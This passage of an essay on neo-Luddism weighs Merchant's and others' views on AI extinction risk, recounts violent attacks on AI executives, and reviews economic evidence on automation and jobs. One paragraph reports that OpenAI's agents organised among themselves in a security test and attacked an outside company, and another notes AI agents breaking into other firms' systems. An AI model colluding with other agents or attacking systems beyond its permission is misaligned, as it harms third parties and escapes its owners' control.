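Christian and conservative reviewers generally liked the book more than secular reviewers did. The secular reviewers complained that the Machine covers too much and that Kingsnorth's attachment to roots and peoples has nationalist overtones. The complaint about breadth is serious, because if the Machine includes supermarkets, sexual liberation, wind farms and chatbots, nobody can use the idea to decide which to fight first. Berry's tests for a new tool were more modest and much easier to use.

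Kingsnorth writes about an entire civilisation, but his remedy is nearly as personal as Lane's. A household that refuses AI does not help the translators on reduced rates or the residents beside a data centre, and he says little about who should bargain for them. The 1996 congress also diagnosed a vast problem and then offered domestic advice. In Kingsnorth's defence, a religious person may think some things are wrong to use whether or not refusing them changes the world.

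### Merchant and the fear of extinction

Labour Luddites have tended to distrust talk of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. In April 2023 Hendrix (2023) interviewed Merchant about a newspaper column headed "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be". Merchant and others now say that AI companies engage in "doom marketing", advertising the danger of their products to make them look powerful to investors, customers and governments.

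In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Friends who rarely discussed AI began asking Merchant (2026) whether they were going to die, and he told them no in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, published on 12 September.

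He wrote that AI companies have let their systems hack other firms, given the government automatically generated kill lists, and sold software whose explicit purpose is to replace workers. But he argues that AI did these things because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed" it, so the danger lies in the people and corporations that profit from deploying it. He makes the same argument about job losses, which he blames on managers because he thinks robots cannot take jobs. He finds this argument hopeful because the public can stop a company.

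Merchant nevertheless suggested that the alarm might strengthen the movement against big tech. AI executives had issued the same warning in 2023, when it was easier to dismiss them as eccentrics. By 2026 their companies were far richer, people had seen more of the executives' behaviour and what data centres cost, and stories about AI models "going rogue" were constant. The risk of extinction became one more reason to distrust an industry many people already disliked. There was some early support for this in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the builders' own admissions while promoting a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI.

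Merchant shares much of his case with the AI ethics camp, the researchers and critics who put present harms such as exploited labour, surveillance and bias before existential risk. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote that paper, later wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with the sociologist Alex Hanna. When a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied that AI's harms follow "from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Merchant makes nearly the same argument in his essay. In *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say*, Merchant (2026) calls Hanna a "friend of the Blood", a reference to his newsletter.

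Neo-Luddites disagree about how to respond to the fear of extinction. Bender and Hanna see those who predict doom and those who predict abundance as both selling AI by exaggerating what it can do, and they recommend ridicule. On that view, a movement that recruits through fear of extinction is repeating the industry's advertising. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed, and Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that it draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Merchant is more willing to accept allies who are frightened for reasons he rejects. He also wisely concedes that the technology is sophisticated. AI agents have broken into other companies' systems, which makes it hard to keep describing AI as little more than a generator of plausible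 text.

The best evidence is against the charge of distraction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers worry more about catastrophe, but no less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. A survey experiment can't show how journalists and legislators divide their time, so some distraction may still occur among them. Even so, Merchant's guess that the two fears can support each other looks more plausible than the view that they compete. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) went further and told readers to be afraid and regulate aggressively.

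### Are the warnings sincere?

Those who fear extinction reply that the people issuing the warnings are sincere. Coxon wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt", and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. Employees had to stay six months to receive them, and he had stayed four. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he was unlikely to be promoting the company by saying that it is gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees had publicly agreed with him.

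Support also came from Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, points out that Hubinger had given similar warnings since at least 2022, before Anthropic had a product to sell. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, still calls AI companies flawed messengers because they have reasons to market themselves, shift blame and shape regulation in their favour.

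This is good evidence against the cruder form of the charge, that nobody in the laboratories believes what they are saying. The subtler charge, that marketing departments make use of fears the researchers sincerely hold, could still be true. Sincere beliefs can also be wrong, and Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement.

Merchant raised a better question with the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor on his podcast: if the laboratories believe this, why are they still building AI? Anthropic's founders thought that their former colleagues at OpenAI paid too little attention to safety, and that they themselves had at best a small chance of steering the world towards a better outcome. A labour Luddite will recognise the form of this argument, because any mill owner could have said that a worse owner would install the machines if he did not.

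Merchant's claim that AI does harm because people direct it is harder to defend after August 2026, when the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's agents had organised among themselves during a security test and attacked an outside company. Merchant can still hold OpenAI responsible, because it built the agents and ran the test. But a company can be responsible for harm it never directed, as the owner of an escaped dog is. Merchant treats responsibility and direction as the same thing, while the people who fear extinction are worried about harm that AI's owners are responsible for but did not direct. An unplanned break-in is far from the end of humanity, but it does mean that anyone who wants to control AI through its owners also has to ask how well they control it.

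### Kaczynski and the first neo-Luddites

The neo-Luddites of the 1990s had to answer for Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who shared many of their opinions. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23 others with bombs. In a 35,000-word essay published in 1995, he argued that the industrial system was beyond human control and that people were not made to live in it. The FBI circulated the essay to academics, including Kirkpatrick Sale.

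Sale wrote in The Nation that September that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views", but he called Kaczynski's essay "woodenly written", repetitive and ill-argued. Bauerlein (1996), in *The Luddites are Back*, thought Kaczynski could have lifted some of his points straight from the books of Sale, Glendinning, Mander or Berry.

Sale shared Kaczynski's diagnosis but did not support the bombings. His own machine-breaking was limited to hitting a computer with a sledgehammer on stage. The organiser of the 1996 congress had planned it around a "nonresistant Luddism" that would transform society without confrontation. The congress opened ten days after Kaczynski's arrest, and the delegates rejected even the original Luddites' violence.

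Kaczynski's violence also differed from frame-breaking in its purpose. The knitters smashed the frames that were undercutting them, while Kaczynski wrote that he had killed people to get his message before the public. He killed a computer-shop owner, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist, and their deaths stopped no machines.

GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), from an international research network on extremism, calls him the ideological forefather of modern anti-technology extremism. It draws on the political scientist Mauro Lubrano, who found similar ideas among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. All three see technology as one vast machine that people must dismantle completely. Kingsnorth holds a similar view but responds with prayer and self-restraint. GNET also cites a survey that found a robust association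 between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This association does not show that the fear causes the support, and few people who tell a pollster that violence is justified ever commit any.

### The attacks of April 2026

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside.

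Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes petrol bombs under federal law. The complaint alleges that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026). The city's district attorney added charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, as Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), his lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial.

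The authorities allege that the suspect was motivated by fear of extinction, not the loss of a job. Reuters' *Man charged after Molotov cocktail attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that, according to FBI agents, he was carrying an "anti-AI" document of his own that threatened Altman. The writings that court documents attribute to him include the phrase "our impending extinction" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). If the allegation and his lawyer's account are both true, ideas and illness may each have played a part, but nobody outside the case can say how much.

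Two days later police arrested a man and a woman on suspicion of firing a gun outside the same house. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels to the Industrial Revolution*, grouped the two incidents, but the authorities had attributed only the first to hatred of AI. In *Why the AI backlash has turned violent*, Merchant acknowledged that little was known about the pair's motives. The clearest link to a local grievance came from Indianapolis, where earlier that week someone had fired 13 shots into the front door of a city councillor who supported a data centre. The attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers".

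Altman wrote that he empathised with anti-technology sentiment but wanted everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Reporters also questioned groups that campaign to halt AI, as Goldman (2026) described in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. One comment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) seems about right in saying that it is unfair to blame the AI safety community for the attacks, but that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action, so the community has to work to prevent that.

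Merchant, the most prominent labour Luddite to respond, focused on explaining the anger. In passages quoted in The Week's *AI*, he wrote that executives had spent years warning that AI would automate millions of jobs and "might literally end humanity", yet seemed shocked that people had listened. He thought ordinary people had good reason to hate AI and that the backlash would probably get worse. This explanation fits the councillor's house and the peaceful votes against data centres better than the petrol bomb. It also creates a problem for his September essay. If fear of extinction, which Merchant believes is mistaken, can bring people into the movement, it can bring in someone who thinks that killing an executive would save the human race.

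Labour Luddites can draw a clearer distinction from their own history, between damaging property and harming people. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", a phrase the Lowy Institute repeats in urging governments not to confuse scepticism about technology with extremism. Merchant and Hayes discuss Flock's surveillance cameras in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*. People who destroy these cameras break the law and cost someone money, but they target the device they object to. A petrol bomb or a bullet aimed at a house may damage only a gate or a door, but it can kill whoever is inside.

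The original Luddites did not always keep to that distinction either. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Will Be Met With Violence* compares the attack on Altman to the murder of the mill owner William Horsfall in 1812, and condemns violence against AI's builders as both wrong and useless. It warns that opponents may increasingly attack people because they are easier to reach than the machinery. GNET noted in June that executives and researchers have been targets since at least the Unabomber, though few of the attacks were lethal, and warned that the attack on Altman could inspire imitators. Horsfall's murder did not save the croppers' trade from the shearing frames, and the authorities hanged George Mellor, the 22-year-old who shot him.

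## Do economists and defenders of technology refute the Luddites?

The most common argument against the Luddites is that they misunderstood economics. Economists call the supposed mistake the Luddite fallacy, the belief that labour-saving machines cause lasting unemployment across the whole economy. Some defenders of technology also make the moral charge that people who slow down useful inventions cause deaths.

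### The Luddite fallacy

The fallacy is to assume that there is a fixed amount of work, so that every job a machine takes is gone for good. But a frame that makes stockings with half the labour also makes them cheaper. Customers then buy more stockings, or spend the savings on other things that people earn a living making. In the longer run, new kinds of work appear. Britain had far more jobs in 1900 than in 1811, despite the machinery it had installed in between.

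This is a good answer to the claim that machines will end work in general, but not to the claim that a machine will ruin the people now doing a particular job, perhaps for the rest of their lives, because the new jobs may go to other people in other towns a generation later. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in 1830 and about 43,000 in 1850, and their pay had collapsed well before their numbers did. The economist David Ricardo had once thought that machinery benefited every class, but in 1821 he changed his mind and wrote that workers' fear of it was consistent with sound economics.

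Nearly all Luddite arguments, then and now, concern particular workers. The knitters wanted the old piece rates back and the croppers wanted to keep their trade; neither group had a theory of national employment. Merchant blames managers for degrading particular jobs, and Mueller worries about workers losing their bargaining power. Sadowski thinks machines cannot produce value without workers, which is almost the opposite of the Luddite fallacy.

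### Displacement and new tasks

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, offer a model that allows for both the harm and the recovery. They treat production as a list of tasks, each of which goes either to people or to machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines, which they call displacement. It also makes production cheaper, so output grows and employers need more people for the tasks that remain. New tasks at which people have the advantage then bring labour back in, which they call reinstatement. Leaving aside shifts between industries, the effect on the total that employers pay in wages is roughly:

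*growth in total wages = productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect*

Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of all income, and automation cuts their share to 54 per cent. Total wages will fall unless output rises by more than 11 per cent. The worst machine for workers is therefore one that is just cheap enough to replace them but adds little to output. This partly supports Mueller's view that owners may install a machine to discipline workers even when it saves little money.

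In this model, automation always lowers labour's share of income and new tasks always raise it. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer has changed over time. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement of workers by automation, weaker reinstatement of workers through new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

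The model also makes the Luddite fallacy look less like an error of logic. New tasks help workers only if people are relatively better at them than machines are. The reassuring historical evidence comes from machines that could each do only a few things. If AI could learn each new task as soon as somebody invented it, reinstatement might fail. Economists can reply that as long as computing power is scarce, it will be profitable to leave some tasks to people. That is probably right, but those tasks might not pay enough to live on.

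### How long did British workers wait?

The best-known evidence that workers can lose for decades comes from the Luddites' own period. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) finds that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. If both figures use the same prices, labour's share of income fell by about 23 per cent (1.12 ÷ 1.46 ≈ 0.77). Wages began to catch up only in 1840, when a cropper who was twenty in 1812 would have been forty-eight. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent.

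Allen attributes the delay in wage growth to a shortage of capital. New inventions raised the demand for factories, machines and housing, so profits took a larger share of income. Capitalists saved and invested part of those profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to grow with output. Population growth also contributed to the delay. When Allen ran his model without the period's population growth, the pause in wages disappeared.

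Other historians dispute the numbers. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that Allen's method should have given a rise in output per worker of 39 per cent, and that Allen's own price index puts the rise in wages at 18 per cent. Gregory Clark, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, have published much higher estimates of wages. The choice makes a great deal of difference to the result:

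| Wage estimate, 1780–1840 | Rise in real wages | Rise in output per worker | Implied change in labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein's, with Allen's output figure | 12% | 46% | −23% |
| Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% | 39% | −15% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf's | 35% | 39% | −3% |
| Clark's | 46.5% | 39% | +5% |

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher estimates. His main objection concerns the condition about prices. Workers spent their wages largely on food, while the economy's output included cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. An employer could pay out the same share of his revenue as before while the worker could afford hardly any more bread. When Crafts measures wages in the prices of what Britain produced, he finds that labour's share rose from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 59 per cent in 1840, and that the growing share of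 profits came at the expense of landlords.

If Crafts is right, the industrialists did not get rich by taking a larger share of income from labour as a whole. He still finds that what workers could buy rose by only 11.6 per cent in the fifty years to 1820. He considers this a good outcome for a population growing so quickly, though it would not have seemed so to a family waiting for the benefits. All these figures are national averages, so even Clark's optimistic series can't show that the croppers recovered.

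### Has AI started to take jobs?

The American evidence so far points to a narrow group of losers, mostly people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and sorts occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. The exposed group is therefore 19 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

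The first version of this study, in August 2025, put the relative decline at 13 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since adopted a simpler measure, on which the 2025 figure was 15 per cent, so the rise to 19 overstates the change. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and it is largest where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them, as one would expect if AI were the cause. But when the researchers adjust for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs falls by about half. Some of the trends also began before ChatGPT. The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

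Danish researchers can see which workplaces have adopted AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The updated version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), compares users of AI chatbots with similar non-users and rules out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent. Denmark had the same decline in young workers' jobs in exposed occupations, but the firms that adopted chatbots did not drive it.

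That finding counts against blaming the American decline on AI, and against Merchant's account of managers choosing to replace people. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is a better test of cause than comparing occupations, but it cannot detect harm that falls equally on both groups. The official records cover only employees, so they leave out freelance translators. The data end in December 2024, when most people were using AI to answer questions and draft text.

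Later Danish data look worse for workers. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each with its own earlier growth. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen about 11 per cent further below trend than at firms that did not use AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which were hiring less. The economists make no causal claim either, because a firm's decision to adopt AI may be part of a wider plan that also affects its hiring.

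The move from chatbots to agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, may explain part of the difference. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) used 34.8 million American job advertisements and measured each firm's exposure to agents by how its share price moved with their use. Firms one standard deviation more exposed advertised 2.1 per cent fewer jobs than otherwise expected over the next six months, and the decline was concentrated in non-senior posts. Exposure to AI in general did not predict job advertising once he controlled for exposure to agents. However, investors may have been identifying firms that were going to hire less anyway.

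Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, come closer to isolating a cause. They study a company's foreign subsidiaries after the company adopts AI, since a subsidiary's local hiring troubles are less likely to have prompted the decision. Across 41 countries, the junior share of the workforce fell, but mainly because these firms added senior staff rather than cutting junior jobs. The junior share can therefore fall without anyone losing work.

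Studies of new graduates disagree too. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) ranks college majors by their exposure to AI. For the most exposed majors, it found that the chance of finding a first job fell by five percentage points and initial earnings fell by 13 per cent, as reported in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026). About half of the loss in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paid industries such as restaurants and retail. Yet *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. The two studies could both be right, because Fairlie and Wu look at recent graduates as a whole, and a computer science graduate who is waiting tables does not count as unemployed. But the Economic Policy Institute, a think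 tank usually sympathetic to unions, also concludes in *Class of 2026* that exposure to AI does not seem to be driving the weak market for graduates.

The largest headline number for missing jobs is the weakest evidence about their cause. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers behind the estimate mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible reasons. The figure also depends heavily on the method. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon extended the 2015 to 2019 trend for a group of white-collar industries and found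 about twice as many missing jobs.

None of this supports the belief that AI has already caused mass unemployment. There is reasonable but contested evidence that AI is making it harder for some young people to start a career. Labour Luddites have few ways to help them, because people who have not yet been hired usually have no union and no contract to enforce. The Hollywood writers' minimum staffing rules are one of the few gains that would help newcomers.

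### The Luddite Awards and the techno-optimists

Political attacks on Luddism have often targeted people who are not Luddites. In the mid-2010s the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, gave out annual Luddite Awards. Its nominees for 2015 included governments that protected taxi drivers from ride-hailing firms and American states that restricted number-plate cameras, the kind of device Flock sells. A labour Luddite would gladly defend both policies. But the public, in an online vote, gave the award to the "alarmists" who had warned that AI could destroy humanity, among them Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

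Musk had co-founded OpenAI a month before ITIF announced the result. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, granted that neither man was personally a Luddite but accused them of encouraging a neo-Luddite mood. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control the reaction. ITIF had grouped people who feared losing control of AI with people who objected to those controlling it. Labour Luddites have since put much effort into opposing Musk's companies and dismissing his warnings as marketing.

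Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made a broader attack in two 2023 essays. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he dismissed the fear of mass unemployment as the old fallacy that there is a fixed amount of work. He also suspected that some executives who called for regulation wanted to keep out competitors. This resembles Merchant's charge of doom marketing, but Andreessen concluded that governments should leave AI companies alone.

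*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed in October. Techno-optimism is the view that faster technological growth is the main source of human welfare and should not be slowed. Andreessen listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he opposed. His list of patron saints included a leading account from effective accelerationism, an online movement for building AI as fast as possible. He wrote that slowing AI at all would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder".

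Andreessen's economic case is strongest on the total gains. He cites William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, while the rest goes to society. If that is roughly right, it is a serious objection to Glendinning's plan to dismantle whole classes of technology. But a cropper's share of the gain was slightly cheaper cloth, which did not make up for losing his living. Economists often say that the winners from a new machine gain enough to compensate the losers, but Labour Luddites ask who will make them do so.

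### The cost of delay

Calling delay murder is an exaggeration, but delaying a technology can cause deaths. Golden Rice, a crop genetically engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, met years of opposition from environmental groups. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over a decade. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover have since argued that the rice was late largely because breeders had not yet made it yield well enough for farmers, so opponents may deserve only part of the blame. Even a small part of that loss would be a serious harm, and genetic engineering is on Glendinning's list.

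In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29 per cent more cancers than those working in the usual way, with 44 per cent fewer readings. Results published in The Lancet in 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common with AI. A health service that refused this tool to protect radiologists' hours would harm patients. Few labour Luddites, if any, appear to have proposed that, and the radiologists in the trial still made the decisions.

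Most of the time between the first mammogram and the final result was spent on testing, which patients have good reason to want. Drugs take even longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule for a lung fibrosis treatment, and had a candidate in about 18 months. It began testing the drug in people in 2021, and the first published results from patients, 71 of them, appeared in 2025. In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof as soon as it is written, AI was settling famous open problems by 2026. Medicine has no equally quick check, so a somewhat slower AI industry would not necessarily delay treatments by the same amount.

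The harm a delay does also depends on what people are delaying. Rules about who gets paid for a film script do not delay cures, and a guarantee to workers can even speed up the adoption of a machine, as it did when the longshoremen accepted containers. The objection is strongest against the campaigns to stop data centres. A county that bans one cannot block the computers that would have generated advertisements without also blocking those that would have served medical research. The loss to medicine then depends on whether the developer builds somewhere else, which is harder under a statewide or national moratorium than after a single county's refusal.
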